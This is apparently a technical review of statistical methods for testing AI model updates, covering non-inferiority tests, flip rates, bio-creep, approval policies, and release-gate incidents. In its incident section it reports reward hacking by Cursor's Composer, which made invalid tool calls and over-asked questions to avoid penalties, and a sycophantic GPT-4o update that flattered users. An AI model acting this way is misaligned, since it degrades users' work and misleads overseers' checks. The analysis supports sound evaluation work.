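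A guarantee that doesn't rely on the bell curve can require far more cases. Zhang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent cases and scores within a known range. For right-or-wrong scores and a 1-point margin, an update that is as good as the old version would need about 60,000 cases to have even a 50% chance of passing. No updates passed in their own trial on images of handwritten digits, which used 35 to 37 test cases for each digit and a 3-point margin. At a 5% error rate, a new version would have had to score about 38 points higher than the old one on every digit, which was impossible because the old version already got about 95% right.

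All these calculations treat the cases as independent. Ten scans of one patient provide less information than one scan from each of ten patients, because an update that fails on one scan may well fail on the patient's other scans. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts non-inferiority tests to such grouped data. The usual correction multiplies N by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the average number of cases in a cluster and r is the correlation between their changes.

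When clusters are large, even a small correlation between questions in the same cluster can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of one benchmark into 14 subjects, averaging about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.036 raised the number of questions needed to detect their difference from 432 to 13,621. This correction is itself uncertain with only 14 subjects, and it is needed only when they stand in for others that the test left out. A developer who cares about exactly these 14 doesn't need it, because there is no uncertainty about which subjects to include.

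### Flips that would have happened anyway

Some answers change between right and wrong because of randomness in the model rather than the update. A developer can measure how often this happens by running the old version twice on the same cases and counting the answers that change.

Kübler and colleagues did so with a Llama model set to choose the most likely word every time. This should produce identical answers, but 1.3% of the results flipped. Keeping the weights the same but changing the hardware or software that runs the model flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so small differences in the order of the calculations can change which word the model chooses.

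If the update involves retraining, the developer should also retrain the old version, changing only the random starting point. When Xie and colleagues did this, the negative flip rate ranged from 1.95% to 11.43% across seven tasks. The highest figure came from a task with only about 300 test cases. An update that breaks 4% of cases may therefore be no more disruptive than retraining the same model.

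*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", which a developer can measure by running the same questions again, from "data noise", the uncertainty about which questions ended up in the test. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, but only more questions or a paired comparison can reduce data noise.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated answers to judge whether individual questions had really changed. The method adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Each of four models answered 2,000 questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. For each question, the index is

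(share right with the new version − share right with the old version) / standard error of the difference.

Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions reliably better and 254 reliably worse. Both versions were always right or always wrong on most of the remaining questions. Losses outnumbered gains in law, while the other three subjects improved. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, physics was the subject that got worse.

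Comparing one answer from each version gave less complete results. In the Llama update, this comparison showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. Of the 329 flips it did find, 83 (25%) were within the index's allowance for noise.

However, the index probably counts too much noise as change. It uses one standard error for all questions, and that error is small because many questions had perfectly consistent answers. In both updates, a difference of two right answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers from the same model will differ by at least two right answers about half the time. The finding that many answers moved in both directions still looks sound, because many of the changes were much larger. The median change among the changed Qwen questions was nine answers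 in ten.

Randomly relabelling the versions, which Cacioli did as a further check, doesn't solve the problem. If the relabelling swaps a question's two sets of answers, as the results suggest, a large gain becomes an equally large loss and still counts as reliable. A better baseline would be to collect another ten answers per question from the old version and count how many "reliable" changes appear between its two sets of answers.

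### Testing many subgroups

Testing many subgroups creates one problem when the developer is searching for losses and a different one when every subgroup has to pass.

Each test in a search can raise a false alarm. If an update has harmed nobody and the developer runs 20 independent tests at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests must use a 0.25% error rate. This makes real losses harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

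If every subgroup must pass a non-inferiority test, no correction for multiple testing is needed to control false approvals. An update with an unacceptable loss in one group is approved only if it passes that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding groups can't raise this rate, because the update must pass their tests as well.

Zhang and colleagues compared two approval rules in a simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases each. The margin was 2 points, and the update lowered one group's score by 2.2 points while improving all the others. When every group had to pass, the update was approved 2.6% of the time. When only statistically significant harm could block it, with the usual correction for many tests, it was approved 99.7% of the time. The simulation shows that a correction meant to prevent false alarms can make false approval more likely, although these approvals would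 have done little extra damage because the true loss was only 0.2 points over the margin.

If every group must pass, the developer will reject many good updates. Suppose an update performs as well as the old model on all 20 groups, and each test has 80% power. The chance of passing all 20 independent tests is then 0.8^20, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% requires nearly 99% power per test. With a flip rate of 7.17% and a 2-point margin, each group would then need about 2,770 cases instead of 1,110, or about 55,000 in total. An update that improves every group would need fewer cases.

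Testing several versions of an update requires a correction for the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Approving any candidate that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time, compared with 3% after the correction. A developer can avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on separate data and testing only that one.

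### Borrowing evidence from other groups

Collecting thousands of cases for every subgroup is often impossible, so a developer may have to combine evidence across groups. Complete pooling treats them as one large group. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that this was the best way to detect a loss spread over many tasks, while a test based on the worst task was better when the loss was in only one. In one compressed Llama model, average accuracy had fallen by only 0.11 points, and the p-value was 21% with pooling but 1.4% with the worst-task test. They tested 17 model variants, so one p-value that low could be chance.

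Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each group's measured change towards the average for all groups, and moves it further when the group has few cases. In the simplest version, the estimate is

w × the group's own change + (1 − w) × the average change, where w = t²/(t² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the group's own result, and t is the standard deviation of the true changes across groups. The developer estimates t from all the groups together. If the groups seem to have changed by similar amounts, t is small and each group's estimate stays close to the average.

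Suppose a group has 50 cases, the flip rate is 7.17%, and the average change is zero. The standard error is 3.8 points. If the group shows no change, its own data rule out only losses above 6.2 points. If the true changes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points, partial pooling reduces this limit to 2.9 points.

The improvement depends on the group's true change coming from the same distribution as the other groups' changes. If this group showed a 10-point loss, partial pooling would shrink the estimate to 2.2 points and put the upper limit at 5.1. That would be reasonable if the loss were mostly chance, but badly wrong if the update affected this group differently. Siddappa and colleagues' patients without laboratory results were such a group, because the update added data that they didn't have.

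Partial pooling is therefore safest when there is no particular reason to treat the groups as different, such as when hospitals have the same equipment and similar patients. A developer who suspects that an update will affect one group differently should collect enough cases to judge that group separately. An extreme result in a small group is also a reason to collect more cases before relying on the pooled estimate.

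### Bounding rare failures

For some failures, such as missing a collapsed lung or giving dangerous advice that the old version would have refused to give, even a 1-point loss is too much. A developer may want to know how often an update introduces these failures. The useful limit is then on the negative flip rate itself, since positive flips elsewhere don't make up for them.

If the true rate of negative flips is q, the chance of seeing none in N independent cases is (1 − q)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on q of about 3/N. The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 cases with no flips, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no flips. One flip in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. These limits assume that the cases are independent, so 300 rewordings of one dangerous request would give much weaker evidence than 300 separate requests.

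All these limits apply only to the kinds of cases in the test, however large the sample. Zhang and colleagues exclude undiscovered groups and later changes in the data from their guarantee.

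## Why a series of acceptable updates can add up to a large loss

Developers who keep updating a model make the same release decision repeatedly. Limiting the loss from each update doesn't limit the total loss across many updates, so a release rule that is safe for a single update may not be safe over fifty.

Accepted losses can add up over a series of updates. Suppose a developer compares each new version with the one it replaces and accepts a loss in accuracy of up to 2 points. Ten updates can lower accuracy by 20 points, even though each stays within the margin. If the developer instead compares every version with the same early version, the total accepted loss never exceeds 2 points.

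Losses can add up even when every test works correctly. At a flip rate of 7.17%, an update that is truly 1 point worse passes a non-inferiority test with 1,110 cases and a 2-point margin about a third of the time. Passing it is correct, because the loss is within the margin. If a developer tried 30 such updates in a row, about ten would pass, and the model would end up about 10 points worse. A larger test would speed up the decline, because with 4,430 cases each of these updates would pass 80% of the time. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and in their field it happens when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed.

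Mistaken approvals also accumulate. If a test approves an unacceptable update 5% of the time, and a developer tests 50 unacceptable candidates independently, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A developer testing one candidate every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor ships its coding model, would run about 1,750 tests a year. Even if only 1% of those candidates were unacceptable, the chance of approving at least one of them would be about 60%. The chance may be lower when successive versions are nearly identical and face the same test cases, because the errors then tend to be correlated.

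### Policies for approving one update after another

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats repeated approval as online hypothesis testing, in which candidates arrive one at a time and each decision is made before the later ones are known. The developer can use earlier results to choose what to propose next, and may propose worse versions. Each candidate joins a pool, and the approval policy tests it on newly collected cases until it passes or its time runs out.

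The examples are classifiers that separate sick patients from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version is an acceptable replacement for an old one if neither measure has fallen by more than a set margin and at least one has risen. The simulations used a margin of 5 points.

The two simplest policies in the comparison were keeping the first version forever and approving every candidate. Two others tested each candidate at a 5% error rate, one against the current version and the other against the first version. The last two, BAC and BABR, are named after the error rates they control and require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

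The Bad Approval Count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so a slow decline eventually counts as an error even if every step was small.

A policy that keeps this count below 0.2 starts with an error budget of 0.2. Each test uses up a share of the budget equal to the highest chance of wrongly approving that candidate. If the budget is spread evenly over 15 candidates, each test can have an error rate of about 1.3%. Once a test is older than the window, its share returns to the budget. Without a window, the budget would only shrink, and later tests would become almost impossible to pass. But the window also weakens the guarantee, because a limit of 0.2 for every 15 steps still permits about two bad approvals in 150 steps.

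The policy compares the candidate with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. It doesn't have to split a candidate's share among the earlier versions, for the same reason that tests of many subgroups need no correction when every subgroup has to pass.

The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) tolerate more errors while the model is improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has also tested as better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for loss. The two ratios, both calculated within the window, are

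bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = benchmarks that are not really better / (1 + new benchmarks).

The policy limits the ratio of each fraction's expected numerator to its expected denominator. Each new benchmark therefore increases the developer's budget, and the first can double it. If the policy divided by the number of approvals instead, a developer could easily raise that number by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

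The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. In the "declining" simulation, which lasted 200 steps, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the "alternating" simulation, candidates improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In the "improving" simulation, the developer retrained the model on a growing dataset for 40 steps.

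| Policy | Declining, at the end | Alternating, at the end | Improving, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

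Comparing candidates only with the current version led to bio-creep. After about nine updates in the declining simulation, the model had lost about 7 points on both measures, more than the margin. Comparing candidates only with the first version prevented this loss but did not protect later improvements. In the alternating simulation, later versions were so much better than the first that poor candidates passed easily, and the model lost about half of what it had gained. BAC and BABR avoided both failures because they use every approved version as a reference.

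This protection also delayed good updates. In the improving simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but BAC approved only about three versions, including the first, while the policy of approving everything went through 39. As a result, sensitivity over the whole run was nearly 10 points lower with BAC than with approving everything, though only about 2 points lower than with the two simple tests. In another simulation, where every candidate was a large improvement, BAC's average was about 4 points below that of approving everything.

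The declining candidates were designed to cause bio-creep, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could review a model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### When the population changes

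The BAC and BABR guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that kept changing, which made candidates that were worse on average look better for a while. The BAC policy sometimes approved them, and average sensitivity over the run was 2.5 points lower than it would have been if the developer had kept the first version.

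Keeping the first version isn't always safe either, because its performance can also decline as the population changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore limits the average error of whatever system is in use, instead of comparing versions. The system can decline to answer, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, and each refusal adds a fixed penalty on the same scale as the errors.

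The method runs several approval strategies, ranging from always refusing to answer to approving every update immediately. After each batch of cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × error), where the error is the strategy's average on that batch and λ sets how quickly the weights respond, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Strategies that have done well gain influence, and if none of the models does well, the system mostly refuses to answer.

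The guarantee is that the expected average error over the whole period, including a penalty for each refusal, stays below the penalty for one refusal plus a margin. It holds even if the population changes in response to the updates, but it requires a known limit on how far any candidate's error can rise above its recent average from one step to the next, and a fresh batch of representative cases with correct answers at every step.

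In return, the developer accepts that the system won't answer some cases. The average can also hide a bad period, and the method can miss a loss in one subgroup because it tracks only one measure. The limit in Feng's simulations was also loose. Feng set the penalty for a refusal equal to the first model's error and the margin to 60% of that, so the guarantee allowed an average error 60% higher than the first model's.

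The results were much better than the guarantee. A version that chose among 12 strategies did about as well as the best single strategy, or better, in each of four simulations with different patterns of change. On ten years of intensive-care records, the error of a model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when the model was left unchanged. Feng's method kept the average error at about 0.08. Approving every quarterly update without checking it did slightly better, at 0.075, but only because the updates happened to be good.

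### What a reused test set gives away

Collecting and labelling new cases for every update is expensive, so a developer may prefer to reuse one locked test set, which stays out of training and tuning. But the developer learns something about its cases from every result. Suppose the developer makes small changes at random and keeps the ones that pass. Some pass because they are improvements, and others because they happen to suit those cases. As the developer builds on the changes that passed, the model comes to fit the test set, even though nobody has trained it on those cases.

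*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of a developer who does this deliberately. The first model was already the best possible, so every change was harmful. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each one had passed. With a 10% error rate for each test and no correction for reuse, at least one harmful change was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, AUC, the ranking score used for the chest X-ray models, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the test results implied that it had risen by at least 0.02. Some harmful changes would have passed on fresh cases too, because 50 tests give many chances for error, and the simulation doesn't separate this effect from the effect of reusing the cases.

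Even if each test reports only pass or fail, a developer can choose each new candidate based on all the earlier results, so a series of 15 tests could involve any of 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 different candidates. If the developer divided an error budget of 10% equally among all of them, each test would have an error rate of only 0.0003%.

Other methods protect a reused test set by rounding the scores or adding random noise before reporting them. According to Feng and colleagues, the guarantees of these methods require test sets far too large for many medical uses. Feng and colleagues' method reports only pass or fail and uses the budget more efficiently. It can give larger shares to the candidates the developer is most likely to reach, and when a candidate passes, its share becomes available for later tests. The method also accounts for the tendency of similar versions to pass or fail together.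 In the variant that approved the most updates, the developer writes down in advance how the model would change if nobody looked at the test results. Candidates that stay close to this plan face a less strict test.

In the simulation with the deliberate developer, all these corrections kept the chance of approving any harmful change to about 10%. In another simulation, a model that mostly improved was tested up to 15 times on the same 800 cases. Dividing the budget equally led to an average of two approvals, while using a written plan led to 5.5.

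Limiting the feedback to pass or fail makes a rejected update harder to repair, because the developer doesn't learn which task or subgroup got worse. The developer can use a separate set of cases for diagnosis and keep the locked set for the final decision.

In some fields, a developer can easily generate fresh test cases. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied AI systems that analyse experiments, for example to decide whether two drug products deliver the same amount of the active substance. They tested each new version on newly simulated studies of products that differed, and measured how often it wrongly declared them equivalent.

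The method covers an unlimited series of updates by making the error rate for update number r proportional to 1/r², so that the rates add up to a finite total. With the settings used, the first update has an error rate of 0.24% and the tenth 0.0024%, and the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version is at most 0.5%. Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. By the method's formula, the thousandth update needs roughly three times as many simulated studies as the first.

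In one set of trials, a language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs, and the rate of false findings was supposed to stay below 5%. When every proposal went into use, the rate reached 9.8% in the drug studies. With the full method, it never went above 4.5%. Testing updates on the same fixed set of simulated studies each time let versions with rates above 5% through in four of the 20 runs. Those versions failed in situations that the fixed set didn't include, so the cause may have been poor coverage as much as overfitting. In a second example, about product experiments, the fixed set let no versions above 5% through.

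The guarantee covers only the kinds of studies that Sun and colleagues simulated for validation. When they tested the approved drug-study versions in 690 other situations, the rate stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 and reached 5.8% in the worst. Many developers also cannot realistically simulate new cases with known answers.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A developer who is paying for labels will want to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are clear. With an ordinary non-inferiority test, this raises the error rate above 5%, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. An anytime-valid test keeps the error rate at 5% no matter how often the developer checks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) builds such tests from imaginary bets.

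Suppose the margin is 2 points. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the update is acceptable. After each test case, the developer multiplies the money by

1 + 0.5 × (change + 0.02),

where the change is +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. The multiplier is therefore 1.51, 0.51 or 1.01. If the update is really worse by 2 points or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the bets can't make money on average. The chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can check after every case and approve the update as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of approving an unacceptable one.

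With no flips, this takes 302 cases, and each negative flip adds about 68 more. Smaller bets work better when flips are common. The developer can change the bet size at any time, but has to choose it before seeing the next case.

Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of human labels by having an AI judge estimate which version of the model answered each prompt correctly. The human labels correct the judge's errors, so a poor judge makes the test slower but doesn't raise the risk of a wrong decision. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, where the two versions answered 15% of them differently, the method needed 23 to 159 labels to decide whether accuracy had changed by more than 5 points. The decision applies only to the prompts in that collection, not to later user prompts.

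*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method that runs the old and new versions of a model on live requests and pays for labels only on a sample of the cases where their answers differ. If the versions disagree less often than the margin, the update passes without labels. The trials covered 785 updates, 70 of them to small language models that classify text. With a 1-point margin, 56% of the tests on harmless updates needed no labels. The method doesn't cover open-ended answers such as those of a chatbot.

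Balachandran also tests subgroups separately by dividing the error budget among them. In a trial with eight groups, the method found 89% of the losses Balachandran had introduced into particular groups, with three false alarms. The groups have to be defined in advance.

Balachandran uses shrinking error rates for a series of updates, as Sun and colleagues do, and argues that this rules out bio-creep. The shrinking rates do limit mistaken approvals over the whole series, but each update is compared only with the current version, so losses within the margin can still add up. Ten updates with a 1-point margin could lower performance by 10 points. To prevent that, a developer would have to add a comparison with a fixed reference version.

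*PACE* (2026), which tests changes that AI agents make to themselves, controls the error rate of each decision but not of the whole series, so the calculation for 50 unacceptable candidates still applies. *PACE* also tried a correction across the series, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed a real improvement entirely. Sun and colleagues had less trouble with strict tests, probably because they could simulate as many studies as they needed.

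### Labels that arrive late or selectively

A test that lets you look at any time still depends on its other assumptions. In the betting example, each new case has to be a fair draw, whatever the earlier cases showed. If many cases in a row come from one patient or one conversation, the money can reach 20 dollars too easily.

Balachandran's guarantee fails if the outcome influences which cases a team labels, for example if the team labels a case because a user complained about the answer. Changes in the stream of requests can also make the 95% intervals unreliable. In simulations with sudden shifts, the intervals missed the true average at some point in about 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases lowered the miss rate to 6.5% of the restarted intervals, but each restart discards the evidence collected so far.

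Developers sometimes have to wait years to learn whether a model's predictions were correct. The 2019 paper by Feng and colleagues describes a blood test for cancer whose results are checked against whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within 30 months. A developer who updated the test's software every month could replace it 30 times before the results for the first version were complete. A positive test may also lead doctors to look harder for cancer, so the diagnoses would partly depend on the software being tested. The developer could update less often or judge each version by an earlier sign of disease, but that sign might not change in step with the diagnoses.

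## What incident reports show about regression testing and monitoring

Most developers put each update through a release gate, a set of tests it must pass before users receive it. No gate covers everything people do with a system, so developers also release updates in stages and monitor the results. Companies seldom publish how many bad updates these checks stop, but they sometimes explain how one reached users. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account detailed enough to compare with this usual process.

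### The usual order of checks

Regression testing starts with fixed test suites, which developers rerun on every new version to find what it has broken. These suites are repeatable and take few resources to run. Developers can run the same tests on the old and new versions, which makes negative flips easy to count. But a suite can reveal a loss only if someone has written a test for the lost capability.

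Employees then use the new version for their own work, and experts look for odd behaviour. They can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, but they see few cases, and employees may not use the product the way customers do.

In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests while users see only the old version's answers. The developer can then compare the two versions' answers. A shadow run takes extra computing and can't show how users would react to the new version. It also suits single answers better than conversations, because a user's second message replies to the old version's first answer, and the new version may have answered differently.

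The developer next releases the update to a small share of users, in what engineers call a canary release. If the update is bad, it harms few people before the developer withdraws it. A small release is a weak test for rare failures, because showing that their rate is low takes thousands of cases.

In an A/B comparison, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the groups' average results. Random assignment evens out other differences between the groups, so any difference in results too large to be chance should come from the update. But the developer can compare only what the system records, which is usually ratings, clicks and return visits, not whether the answers were right.

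Once everyone has the update, the developer continues monitoring and keeps the old version ready, so that a rollback can restore it.

### Training on users' reactions at Cursor

At Cursor, the same users supply both the training data and much of the evidence about whether training worked. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, in a five-hour cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if they show no significant regressions. The short cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy, but the rewards are noisy, so each round needs a lot of data.

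The new training did better in an A/B comparison on Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, so it's hard to tell how much of the first two changes could be due to chance.

Composer also learned two habits that increased its rewards without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for a failed attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

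The second habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, but the reward never penalized asking too often, so the model made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

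An A/B comparison could have favoured this habit. Suppose a model makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which they keep half. Users keep 82% of the edits overall. If the model asks questions instead of making half of the hard edits, users keep 77 of the remaining 90, or 86%. The share of edits kept rises, but users get five fewer edits that they wanted. Counting kept edits per request would reveal this loss. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the two versions edited, so we can't rule out an effect of this kind in the published 2.28%.

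Cursor argues that a model's cheating is harder to hide when real people judge its work, because each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, and most of the feedback on Composer, Cursor's coding model, arrives within an hour. But a subtle programming error may take weeks to surface, and at one release every five hours, Cursor could put out more than 30 newer versions in a week. Developers could trace the fault by testing a version from the middle of the range and repeatedly halving what remains, but only if they had kept the old versions and the fault had appeared suddenly rather than built up over many small updates.

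### How a sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before the release the company ran fixed tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, had experts talk to the model, and ran safety tests. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users.

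Results on the fixed tests were generally good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test and A/B results and released the new version.

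The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, which then appears as an improvement in the A/B test. Cursor faces the same risk when it trains and evaluates Composer on users' reactions.

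OpenAI had tested the update's main changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the parts of an update therefore can't replace testing the finished version. OpenAI did test the finished version, but without a measure that would have exposed the problem.

The company later concluded that it should have listened to the expert testers. It is less clear that it should always do so, because it doesn't report how often they have doubts about updates that turn out well. If they doubt most updates, always deferring to them would block most releases. A less disruptive option is to measure the suspected problem before deciding, for example by having other people compare a few hundred pairs of answers from the two versions and mark which answer flatters the user more.

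The staged release gave little protection because it moved too quickly. OpenAI began it on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, so everyone had received the update before the company's two days of monitoring began. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Pausing the release at a small share of users would have exposed fewer people, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had looked beyond the ratings on which the update had already done well.

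OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or a changed personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when it can't measure them precisely. It also said it would announce small updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had less reason to connect the change they saw with an update.

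### How three changes made Claude Code worse

The complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 had three causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none involved the model weights. One was the deliberate cut in the default amount of reasoning, and the other two were closer to silent tradeoffs.

On March 26, Anthropic made a change that was supposed to remove the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that resuming would cost less. Because of a bug, the software removed the reasoning again at every later step. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools.

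The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been left idle, which short tests don't include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. It later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't find it.

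The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no losses on the chosen tests, and put it into use on April 16. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

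A bad result on one test out of many can be due to chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how large this test was or whether the 3% drop is relative or absolute. The matching drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also had little reason to wait for stronger evidence, because removing a line from a prompt is easy and the only downside was longer answers.

The three changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Sorting the complaints by date, software version and settings would have made the pattern clearer. For example, none of the changes was active from April 11 to 15, so a complaint from those days needs another explanation, such as a user who hadn't yet installed the fix.

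| Problem | Checks that missed it or let it through | What revealed it | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer: broken tool calls | Training rewards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Composer: avoided edits | Training rewards | Monitoring of how often it edited | Not stated |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Fixed tests, A/B comparison | Some expert testers sensed a problem; monitoring and user feedback confirmed one | 4 days before rollback began |
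| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | Internal tests showed a small loss, which the company accepted | User reports | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | User reports and an investigation | 15 days |
| Claude Code: limits on length | Several weeks of internal tests | Broader tests during the investigation | 4 days |

Broader fixed tests revealed the effect of the length limits, so the poor results of fixed tests in this comparison came from which tests Anthropic ran and under what conditions. Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have. It has also promised a gradual release and a waiting period for any change that could reduce intelligence. None of the three companies' accounts mentions a shadow run, which might have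 revealed the change in GPT-4o's tone, but only if someone had compared the tone of the answers.

Tests also need to use the same settings as customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games with no change to the model. One setting retained the model's earlier reasoning, the kind of information that the Claude Code bug had been deleting. The other allowed compaction, in which the model summarises a long session and continues from the summary. A developer whose tests and product differ in such settings could miss a loss much larger than most in the forgetting experiments.

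For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and its capability tests at the highest. Testing at the highest setting is the right way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but it could easily miss a loss of ability at the settings most people use.

Outsiders also have trouble tracking such losses because the reference version can change from one report to the next. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 compares the model with recent versions of earlier models, whose scores may differ from those OpenAI published before.

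### User reports as evidence

User reports helped expose the problems in both Claude Code and GPT-4o, but complaints can also rise when no update is to blame. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a rise in complaints that its programming agent, Codex, had got worse. Neither staff experience nor the main product statistics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team spent a week forming and testing explanations and found no single large fault.

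The team found several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company stopped using it. A bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when a session went through compaction several times, and more sessions were using compaction. The team ruled out other possible causes, including two months of prompt changes and two stray line breaks in each request.

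Users had also been connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better. So some people may have been right that their results were getting worse, even though no update had made the model less capable. The number of users was also growing, which would produce more complaints even if the share of dissatisfied users stayed the same. Complaints can also increase because people's standards rise.

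The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported a correct complaint about a declining model, though he wrote that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In August 2025, a change to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. The company investigated this and other faults over the following weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), these faults affected 16% of requests to another model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour.

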